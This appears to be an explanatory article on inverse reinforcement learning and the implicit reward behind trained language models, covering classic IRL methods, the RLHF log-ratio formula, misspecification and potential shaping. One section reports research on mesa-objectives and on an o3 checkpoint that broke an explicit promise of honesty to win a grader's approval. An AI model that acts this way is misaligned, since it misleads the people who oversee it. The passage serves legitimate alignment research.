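# Inverse reinforcement learning and the reward a trained generative model implicitly optimises

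## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for finding a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, that explains observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that scores well. Researchers developed IRL with human experts, animals and robots in mind, and now also apply it to generative models, chiefly the language models behind chatbots and the diffusion models that produce images. Developers train many of these models against a reward that outsiders rarely see. Even insiders may have only a large neural network whose scores nobody can explain. But anyone can sample the model's behaviour, which raises the question of how much of the reward can be inferred from it.

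### States, actions, rewards

An agent moves through a small maze with a red door. The *state* is the cell where the agent stands, and an *action* is a step north, south, east or west. Each state has a numerical *reward*, which is 1 for the cell with the door and 0 for every other cell. The run ends when the agent reaches the door. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. For example, one policy might always move the agent east from a given cell, while another moves it east four times in five and north otherwise.

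The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a route that reaches the door in three steps has a return of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, and a five-step route has a return of $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, so here it takes the shorter route. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, discount factor and reward together make up a Markov decision process (MDP).

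An observer who knows the maze but not the reward repeatedly watches the agent walk three steps to the door. A reward of 1 at the door would explain this, but so would a reward of 5 at the door or a reward of 1 for touching anything red. A reward of zero everywhere would also explain it, because every route would then be equally good. The observer also has to assume how the agent's behaviour depends on its reward, for instance that it always takes the best route, or that it takes better routes more often. Without some such assumption, the walk to the door is not evidence for any reward.

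### The early work

Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They suggested that an apprentice might acquire a skill by learning the reward behind an expert's performance, and that a scientist might find out what reward a natural system optimises. Examples of the scientific use include bee foraging and birdsong (McGill University lecture slides, 2024).

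Ng and Russell began by characterising every reward for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the observed policy takes action $a_1$ in every state (relabelling the actions makes this true of any deterministic policy). Write $P_a$ for the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, $R$ for the list of rewards, one per state, and $V$ for the list of state values under the observed policy, which works out as $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$. The theorem, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains for a general reader, then comes to this: the policy is optimal exactly when every other action $a$ satisfies

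$$P_{a_1} V \ge P_a V \quad \text{in every state.}$$

The condition is that no other action in any state would lead, on average, to more valuable states. It is linear in $R$ because $V$ is, so a standard linear-programming solver can search the rewards that satisfy it.

Many rewards make the observed behaviour optimal, including one that is zero everywhere. To choose among them, Ng and Russell favoured rewards that maximise the gap in value between the observed action and the next-best one. They also penalised large rewards, which tends to leave only a few states with any reward. They rightly called these preferences heuristics, since the behaviour only rules out some rewards and the analyst's preferences select one from the rest. Anyone reading a claim to have recovered a reward should ask how much of the result came from each.

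Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their motivating example. A driver trades off factors such as following distance, speed, distance to the kerb and a mild preference for the middle lane. They remarked that they could drive well but could not confidently write down the weights. So they assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. They defined the *feature expectations* $\mu(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ as the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. The value of the policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$.

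A learner whose feature expectations lie within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's will therefore score within $\epsilon$ of the expert, whatever the true weights are, so long as their size is bounded. The algorithm works towards such a match in rounds. In each round, it finds the weights on which the expert outscores all the learner's policies so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the learner's policies. It stops once the margin falls to $\epsilon$. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only a little faster than the number of features.

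Abbeel and Ng did not prove that their method recovers the correct reward weights, and they said so. A learner can drive as well as the expert, by the expert's own unknown standard, even when the reward it learned from is wrong. This matters for language models because a recovered reward might be checked by training a new model on it. Good behaviour in the new model is useful, but by Abbeel and Ng's argument it is weak evidence that the recovered reward is the original one.

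Matching averages also leaves the behaviour underdetermined, since many different mixtures of routes have the same feature totals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used a principle from statistics to choose among the distributions over routes that match the observed totals. It took the one with the most entropy, meaning the one that adds no further assumptions. Under that distribution, routes with equal reward are equally likely, and a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward. A strict assumption of optimality would make an expert's mistakes impossible, but here they are only improbable, so the method can cope with people who sometimes take a wrong turn.

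"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Ziebart et al., 2008) tests its method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. The records cover more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks, fitted to a road network of over 300,000 segments. The method learned reward weights for road types, speeds, lanes and turns from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted routes for the remaining 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.7% for the best rival IRL method and 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

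The margin over that rival is about one percentage point, so the lasting contribution was the probabilistic assumption more than the score. The test measured only prediction. Nobody could check the learned penalty for a left turn against the one a Pittsburgh taxi driver really applies. With a trained model, that comparison is sometimes possible because the training reward is on record.

### A language model as a policy

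Language models fit the framework with little adjustment, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. The state is the text so far, and an action is the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one). For example, if the state is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the new state is "The color of the sky is". The run ends when the model picks a special end marker or reaches a length limit. The policy is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token.

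Inferring a reward is easier in some ways for a language model than for the Pittsburgh drivers that Ziebart and colleagues studied. Transitions are deterministic, because adding a given token to a given text always has the same result. Anyone with access to the model's weights can also read the probability of each token directly, whereas Ziebart and colleagues had to estimate drivers' habits from a finite number of trips. But the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the text, so the reward can't be tabulated state by state, as Ng and Russell did for their small problems. Sun and van der Schaar list the reward as the missing component. The task of continuing a sentence doesn't come with a definition of success comparable to the definition of winning in the rules of chess.

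A coarser formulation has only one decision per prompt. The prompt is the state, the entire completion is a single action, and the run then ends. Researchers call this a *contextual bandit*, after the one-armed bandits in casinos, with each possible completion as an arm to pull. The coarser and token-level formulations describe the same policy. If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.9 and then "blue" a probability of 0.5, the completion "is blue" has a probability of 0.45 in both. But the reward is one number per completion in the coarser formulation and one number per token in the other, where the same total can be divided among the tokens in many ways. A claim to have recovered "the reward" of a language model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the reward is per completion or per token.

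Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that made the question popular, uses both pictures. Developers start from a model that can already answer prompts, called the *reference policy* because it is the model before the training stage under study. People compare pairs of completions for the same prompt and mark which they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give completions scores that account for those choices. If the two scores are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the first completion should win with probability $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, so a completion that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to raise its average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the *KL divergence* between the two policies,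 a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q\** that the classical recipe mixes the two pictures, because the reward model scores whole completions and the score arrives only at the last token, while the reinforcement learning algorithm works token by token.

RLHF includes a step that infers a reward from human choices, which is why Sun and van der Schaar treat all of RLHF as a form of IRL. The behaviour observed in that step is people's, whereas an outsider who samples a finished chatbot to infer what shaped it is observing the model. The mathematics is much the same in both cases, so it is easy to move from one question to the other without noticing.

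### Which reward is it optimising?

There is a similar confusion over the phrase "the reward the model is implicitly optimising". Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, describe IRL as a way to uncover the hidden reward that an agent is implicitly optimising, and a few sentences later as a way to recover the reward that guided its training, which is a different thing. The confusion does little harm in their experiments, because they trained small language models themselves, against a toxicity score they had made, and could compare the recovered reward with the real one. An auditor of somebody else's model usually can't. The same confusion appears in current work. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) presents a method that compares a model's successive checkpoints and breaks down its "opaque reward signal" into a short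 weighted list of objectives in plain language. The list may well be a good description of how the model's behaviour changed during training, but it takes further argument to show that it is also what the developers rewarded, or what the model is optimising.

The *training reward* is the signal that developers used to train the model, and their code and logs record it. A *rationalising reward* is any reward under which the observed policy would be optimal, given some assumption about how behaviour depends on reward. There are always many such rewards, and IRL can find them from behaviour alone. The *pursued objective* is what the model's own computation aims at, if it aims at anything, which depends on the model's internals.

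Understanding the reward function used to train an agent is not enough to know what the agent is optimising for. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) claims that it is, and presents this as an advantage of learning a reward separately. But the paper also defines the *reward-result gap*, which is the difference between the reward model used in training and the reward that perfect IRL would recover from the trained agent. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) discusses this gap and adds the objective that the system pursues, called the "mesa-objective". By its definition, a system has a mesa-objective only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it.

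Hubinger and colleagues give a bottle cap as an example of something that fails their definition of an optimiser. A cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, and a person designed it to do so, but it runs no search and has no goal. It still has a rationalising reward, because every system is optimal under a reward of 1 for doing whatever it in fact does and 0 for anything else. So the existence of a reward that explains a model's behaviour is no evidence that the model pursues that reward, or pursues anything. The evidence has to come from something like the reward's simplicity, or how well it predicts behaviour in situations that weren't used to fit it. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure that explicit search is the right criterion. A network might steer persistently towards an outcome without containing an objective that it uses for search, and it's not obvious what to call that.

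The maze with the red door shows how far apart the answers can be. In Hubinger and colleagues' version, every door in training happens to be red and the reward is 1 for reaching a door. When the agent is later put in mazes with blue doors and various red objects, it heads for the red objects. An observer who has watched both sets of mazes will reject a reward for reaching doors and infer one for touching red things, which explains all the behaviour. The example doesn't specify how the network works, so it could be a simple reflex that turns towards whichever side of the view contains more red and then steps forward. Such a network compares no routes and represents no goal, so by their definition it pursues nothing. Watching the agent in those mazes would not distinguish this reflex from a planner that searches for routes ending at something red, whose pursued objective would match the rationalising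 one.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a large language model pursuing its grader's approval behaves identically to one pursuing what its developers intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. (The grader is the automatic process that scores outputs in training.) A reward fitted to that behaviour therefore cannot show which goal the model has. To address this, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what the model believed. They took a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, then fine-tuned two copies, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; in the other, the preferences are swapped.

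They then gave both copies a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The copy that had read that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy 9%. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. An observer with transcripts from only the first copy might reasonably have inferred a reward for finishing tasks, but would have been badly wrong about the second copy. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim.

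### The order of work

Recovering a reward starts with an assumption about how behaviour relates to reward, because without one the model's outputs are not evidence for or against any reward. The next step is to work out which rewards would fit equally well under that assumption, even if the policy were known perfectly. This should come before running an algorithm, which will usually return a single reward even when several fit, making it easy to mistake an arbitrary choice for a finding. The reward can then be extracted by reading a language model's probabilities, by fitting a reward to its outputs, or, for a diffusion model, by comparing the directions in which two models push a noisy image. The result needs testing on prompts and tasks not used in the fit before it is interpreted. A reward that passes these tests describes the behaviour well. Calling it the training reward also requires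 a comparison with the training record, and calling it the model's objective requires experiments that alter the model's beliefs or look inside it.

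## Choosing the assumption that links behaviour to reward

The zero reward that fits the agent in the maze fits any language model too, and so does a less obviously empty one. Let the reward for completion $y$ to prompt $x$ be $\log \pi(y|x)$, the log of the probability that the observed model $\pi$ gives it. Suppose a policy $q$ also earns a payment for its entropy, $H(q) = -\sum_y q(y|x)\log q(y|x)$, which is larger the more evenly $q$ spreads its probability. The total is then

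$$\sum_y q(y|x)\log \pi(y|x) + H(q) = -\sum_y q(y|x)\log\frac{q(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)} = -\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $q = \pi$ uniquely maximises the objective, which means every model is optimal for a reward equal to its own log-probabilities. This holds even for a model trained only to predict web text, without any reward.

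Without the entropy bonus, the optimal policy for the same reward is to always give the most probable completion. What reward and behaviour imply about each other therefore depends on the rule that connects them, called the *behavioural assumption*.

### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer cannot learn both the reward and the rule linking it to behaviour from the behaviour alone. They had people in mind, who depart from rationality in systematic ways. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$ that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

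Any reward is compatible with any policy $\pi$, because the planner could be one that ignores its reward and always outputs $\pi$. This is worse than the ambiguity in the maze, because watching the person in more environments need not reduce it. It also matters for anyone who wants to act on the inferred reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, some reward that fits the evidence makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible.

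The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward, and they find three uninformative explanations that are about as short as possible. The first combines a reward of zero with a planner that always outputs $\pi$. The second gives a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The third gives a reward of −1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Each needs little more than a description of $\pi$, and any explanation of the behaviour must be able to produce $\pi$.

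The sign reversal works on sensible explanations too. For every planner and reward, there is an opposite planner that produces the same behaviour from the opposite reward, and it takes only a few more symbols to describe. So program length barely distinguishes a person who wants to be healthy and plans fairly well from one who wants to be ill and plans very badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann's case that simplicity picks the wrong answer also requires the sensible explanation to be much longer than the empty ones. They argue for this but label it a conjecture. One of their examples is anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner has to specify the size of every such bias. People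 also disagree about which choices are irrational, both across cultures and with their own earlier answers, which suggests that the split into preferences and mistakes contains information that the behaviour doesn't.

This is the weakest step, because an explanation can be very long and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If people do pursue goals through a flawed planner, the shortest program for $\pi$ might simply run that planner on those goals. The three empty explanations would then contain the true one and be slightly longer than it. The argument also seems to prove too much. A physicist could describe the history of the universe as an empty starting state plus a law that lists everything that happened, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics.

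A defender of the conjecture can answer the comparison with physics by saying that a physical theory has to make predictions, while $\pi$ already predicts everything the person would do. Dividing $\pi$ into wants and mistakes adds no predictions, so predictive success can't guide the division. This answer is fair, but the conjecture is still unproved.

Another reply is to use more evidence, such as people saying that they ought to exercise more and watch less television. But speech is also behaviour, and reading it as a report of what someone wants requires an assumption about sincerity. Armstrong and Mindermann still see some hope, because people often agree about each other's motives. People must therefore share some assumptions beyond simplicity, and a few of these might be enough for a machine as well.

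Inferring the reward developers used to train a model is easier than inferring a person's reward, because the planner is the training procedure and the developers have its code. Knowing that training raised the score rather than lowered it rules out the reversed reward. If the question is what the model itself optimises, the planner is the model's own computation, which nobody wrote down, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies in full.

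### The main assumptions

Under *exact optimality*, which Ng and Russell used, a policy gives positive probability only to actions with the highest expected return. This assumption suits language models badly because they give every token in their vocabulary some probability, as Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*. Taken literally, exact optimality would require all of those tokens to be optimal, so every completion of a prompt would have to earn the same total reward.

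Other assumptions allow for inferior choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the two most common. Under *Boltzmann choice*, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

$$\pi(a|s) \propto \exp\big(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. A higher temperature $\alpha$ makes the choice of action closer to uniformly random.

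Under *maximum causal entropy*, the policy maximises its return plus $\alpha$ times its entropy at every step. The solution has the same exponential form, but a *soft Q-function* replaces $Q^*$. For a language model, where each action leads to one known next state $s'$, the soft Q-function satisfies

$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q_{\text{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha\big).$$

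Boltzmann choice values an action as if all later choices will be perfect, while the soft Q-function assumes later choices will also be random and adds a reward for that randomness. Skalse and Abate justify allowing for later randomness in a model of people with the example of a traveller who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with connections that are easy to miss.

Boltzmann choice and maximum causal entropy give the same probabilities when there is only one decision, but not when a model writes token by token. Suppose a model can answer "Yes", worth 1, or begin with "No" and then choose between two endings worth 1 and 0. With $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting, Boltzmann choice makes "Yes" and "No" equally likely, because the best result after either is 1. Under maximum causal entropy, "No" has a soft value of $\log(e^1 + e^0) \approx 1.31$, and the model picks it 58% of the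 time. If the model follows Boltzmann choice, an observer who assumes maximum causal entropy would see an even split and wrongly infer that "Yes" is worth 1.31.

An analyst can't tell from the behaviour alone which assumption is right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any policy that gives every action some probability fits the Boltzmann form for some reward. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann choice can therefore always find a reward that reproduces a language model's behaviour perfectly, so the perfect fit is no evidence for the assumption.

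The remaining assumption is that the policy is optimal for the RLHF objective, which penalises KL divergence from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. An entropy bonus is a special case of this penalty. If there are $N$ possible completions, a policy's entropy equals $\log N$ minus its KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so assuming maximum entropy over completions means assuming a reference policy that gives them all equal probability.

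### The log-ratio formula

For a prompt $x$, training under a KL penalty looks for the policy $q$ that maximises

$$\sum_y q(y|x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y q(y|x)\log\frac{q(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

To find it, define a candidate policy by multiplying each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and dividing by whatever makes the total 1:

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

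Taking logs and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Now substitute this expression for $r$ into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the second is optimal only when $q = \pi$. So the candidate $\pi$ is the unique optimum, and $\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$.

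The rearranged equation is the inverse that IRL needs. Writing $c(x)$ for $\beta \log Z(x)$, it is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + c(x).$$

The first term is the *implicit reward*. An analyst with both models can compute it for any completion without running an IRL algorithm. The analyst usually can't compute $c(x)$, because it depends on the reward for every possible completion, but it is the same for all completions of one prompt. The analyst can therefore use the formula to find the difference in reward between two completions of the same prompt, but not between completions of different prompts.

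### An example with three completions

Suppose a prompt has only three possible completions, A, B and C. The table gives their probabilities before and after training, then the implicit reward at $\beta = 1$, which is the log-ratio of the trained probability to the reference probability. The last column repeats the calculation with a reference probability of one third for each completion.

| Completion | Reference | Trained | Log-ratio to reference | Log-ratio to uniform |
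|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.18 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.41 | −0.51 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.10 | −0.11 |

With the real reference, C has the highest reward, because training tripled its probability and made A and B less likely. With the uniform reference, A has the highest reward, because the trained model produces it most often. Each set of rewards reproduces the trained model exactly when combined with its own reference. With the real reference, the exponentials of the rewards −0.18, −0.41 and 1.10 are about 0.83, 0.67 and 3, and multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

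This stage of training rewarded C. Someone who can only sample the finished model cannot see this and would probably name A. The uniform reference describes what the finished model tends to produce, including every habit it had before this stage. Under exact optimality, the same model would imply equal rewards for all three completions.

Changing $\beta$ rescales the rewards without reordering them. At $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards for completions A, B and C are −0.018, −0.041 and 0.110, and at $\beta = 2$ they are −0.36, −0.81 and 2.20. An analyst who doesn't know $\beta$ can still tell which completion training favoured, and that C's lead over A is about 5.7 times A's lead over B.

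The scale of the recovered reward matters to anyone who trains on it. Suppose an analyst assumes $\beta = 1$, recovers the rewards in the table, and then trains the reference model on them with $\beta = 0.5$. The new model gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.29, 0.09 and 0.62, so it now usually answers C. The scale also matters when a developer adds the reward to another score, such as a length penalty.

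### When the assumption is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper works out exactly how wrong each assumption can be before the inferred reward fails a given test. In the strictest test, the inferred reward must rank all policies in the right order. Boltzmann choice and maximum causal entropy pass it only if the analyst has nothing wrong except the temperature. In an easier test, the inferred reward only needs to have the right optimal policies. Boltzmann choice passes this one as long as the real agent gives every action some probability and the best actions the most. Exact optimality fails both tests if the assumption is wrong in any way.

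These tests do not distinguish small errors from large ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the size of the error, using a distance between rewards that ranges from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0.5 for most pairs. Subtracting one reward from the other would not work, because doubling a reward changes its values but not how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

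Skalse and Abate also show that a slight error in measuring the policy can reverse the inferred reward. Under Boltzmann choice and maximum causal entropy, a small change in reward changes behaviour only slightly, so a tiny reward and its negative produce nearly the same policy. Excluding tiny rewards doesn't solve the problem, since they prove that larger rewards include such pairs too. The log-ratio formula can have a similar problem on prompts where training barely changed the model. If C's probability had gone from 0.100 to 0.101, an analyst who estimated both values from samples could easily get the sign of C's implicit reward wrong.

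Their other main results concern the discount factor and the transition probabilities. In 2022 they had supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking of policies. Two years later they proved that it need not: however small the error, there are cases where the inferred reward is at least 0.5 away from the truth. They explain this with an agent that can go to its destination directly or through a halfway point. Suppose the true reward changes by +90 for reaching the halfway point and −100 for going on from there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the changes cancel, because $90 - 0.9 \times 100 = 0$, and the behaviour stays the same. With 0.95, they come to −5, which counts against the longer route. The changes can be as large as one likes, so the spurious −5 can grow until it outweighs everything else in the reward. (Changes that cancel like this are a case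 of potential shaping, which the next section covers.)

Errors about transitions cause similar problems. In another of their examples, an agent on a slippery grid tries to move right but is equally likely to go straight or slip along either diagonal. One reward function rewards moving straight right. Another penalises it but compensates with higher rewards for the diagonals. On slippery ground, the two give the same average reward and so produce the same behaviour, but on firm ground they favour opposite directions.

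These two problems mostly don't arise for a chatbot that writes a single answer, because appending a token has a known result and developers usually don't discount within an answer. They are more likely to arise for an agent that browses the web or runs code, because the analyst has to estimate how websites and programs respond.

These are worst-case results, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to count against an assumption. Knowing more about the reward can rule out the bad pairs. For example, if we know that only one transition earns any reward, an error in the discount factor can't change which policies are optimal.

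Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also construct a case in which a tiny error in the assumed policy leads to a huge error in the reward, but the error has to be placed deliberately on exactly the actions in the dataset. They then prove that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the average squared error in the reward's parameters is at most a constant times the KL divergence between the real policy and the assumed one. The condition roughly means that raising the reward for something never makes the agent less inclined to choose it. In gridworlds and a lunar-landing game, with simulated biases and real human players, they found that small errors in the model of the player did not cause large errors in the reward.

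The two groups disagree less than it seems. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which removes the ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's examples with discounts and slippery ground. They also measure error in the reward's parameters, so a tiny reward and its negative count as close even though they favour opposite behaviour. Their own condition fails in a simple navigation problem they present. Their result is reassuring for a reward with a few well-chosen features, but much less so for a neural network that can assign any number to any token.

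In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming Boltzmann choice by default badly damaged the inference when the simulated person had some other bias, such as short-sightedness. In many cases, an analyst who identified the kind of bias but got its strength wrong did far better than one who assumed Boltzmann choice. This result and the three-completion example both suggest that, for a trained model, finding out which reference the training used is more useful than estimating $\beta$ precisely.

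### How well real training fits the formula

The log-ratio formula describes the optimum of a particular objective, but real training runs often use a different objective or stop before reaching the optimum. Some developers don't penalise distance from a fixed reference. Exact optimality then describes the optimum, which puts all the probability on the highest-scoring completions, and any variety left in the trained model's answers remains because training stopped early.

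Early stopping can have the same effect as a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues analyse *policy mirror descent*, which uses the current model as the reference at every step. An exact step multiplies each probability by $\exp(r/\tau)$ and rescales, where $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the current model. After $T$ steps with the same reward, the model is therefore proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(Tr/\tau)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. This is the log-ratio formula with $\beta = \tau/T$. If one step gives the three completions probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, a second gives them 0.29, 0.09 and 0.62, and after ten steps C has more than 99.9% of the probability. The order of the implicit rewards is right throughout, but their scale depends on when training stops. A prompt that came up more often in training has in effect had more steps, so even the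 gaps between completions aren't comparable from one prompt to another.

Exact steps aren't practical for a language model because computing $Z(x)$ requires a sum over all possible completions. The developers of Kimi K1.5 and K2 instead replaced the term involving $Z(x)$ with the average reward of the sampled answers. Xu and colleagues show that this adds a second penalty to the objective. The penalty restrains large changes in probability more strongly and is most noticeable when the average reward is low.

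The effect on a recovered reward can be large. For example, a task might give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with $\tau = 0.01$. If the model currently gets a prompt right one time in ten, Xu and colleagues' equations imply that a single update will make right answers about ten times as likely and multiply the probability of wrong ones by about $e^{-10}$. An analyst who applied the log-ratio formula would then estimate the difference in reward as 0.12 instead of 1. For a prompt that the model gets right nine times in ten, the estimate would be 0.90. The formula still gives right answers a higher reward than wrong ones on each prompt, but the analyst might conclude that the developers cared more about easy questions than hard ones, even though the reward was the same for both.

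Clipping also distorts the sizes, and the log-ratio formula doesn't account for it. To save time, developers often train on answers that a slightly older version of the model wrote. They correct for the mismatch by weighting each answer by how much its probability has changed since, and they clip these weights to keep training stable. In common versions of the method, an answer stops affecting the model once its probability has moved past a limit, so a very good answer may gain no more probability in one update than a fairly good one.

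The derivation also assumes that each completion's probability can change independently, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Training on one completion therefore changes the probabilities of others, including some that were never sampled or scored. The formula still assigns these an implicit reward, which reflects how the network generalised rather than a score from the reward model.

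Finally, most chatbots go through several stages of training. If two stages in a row fit the formula, with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and penalty weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the log-ratio between the final model and the original one is

$$\log\frac{\pi_2(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} = \frac{r_1(x,y)}{\beta_1} + \frac{r_2(x,y)}{\beta_2} + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

If the first stage rewarded politeness with $\beta_1 = 0.1$ and the second rewarded correctness with $\beta_2 = 0.05$, correctness counts twice as much as politeness in the total, even if both rewards used the same scale. A stage in which the model imitates written examples has no reward, but it still adds its own log-ratio. To isolate one stage, the analyst needs the checkpoint saved just before it. Outsiders often have only the original and final versions, so the reward they recover combines all the stages.

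## What a policy settles about its reward and what it leaves open

A delivery robot starts its shift by either going home, for a reward of 1, or picking up a parcel, for no reward. Once it has the parcel, it can deliver it for a reward of 2 or drop it for no reward, and either action ends the shift. The robot follows the maximum causal entropy policy with a temperature of 1 and no discounting. It therefore picks up the parcel 76% of the time and delivers 88% of the parcels it picks up.

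Suppose the behavioural assumption is true and an observer knows these percentages exactly, along with everything else about the robot except its four rewards. The observer still can't work out the rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only two independent numbers, and the observer needs four. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives the general count. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function has $nk$ values and a policy has $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, which leaves $n$ unknowns, one for each state. This is called *partial identifiability*, meaning that perfect knowledge of the policy only narrows the reward to a set of possible functions.

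### Potential shaping

The unknowns have a simple form. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a *potential*, with the one condition that it is zero once the run is over. Then change the reward for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ by the discounted change in potential:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this change, *potential shaping*, in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies in every environment. The proof takes a few lines. Over a run through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the added terms sum to

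$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, and the last one is zero. If the run never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to zero. So the return of every run from $s_0$ falls by $\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does. The same sum applies from any later state $s$, where the value of every action falls by $\Phi(s)$. The differences in value between actions therefore don't change, and exact optimality, Boltzmann choice and maximum causal entropy depend only on those differences.

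In the robot's case, let the potential be 5 while it holds the parcel and 0 otherwise.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go home | 1 | 1 |
| Pick up the parcel | 0 | 5 |
| Deliver it | 2 | −3 |
| Drop it | 0 | −5 |

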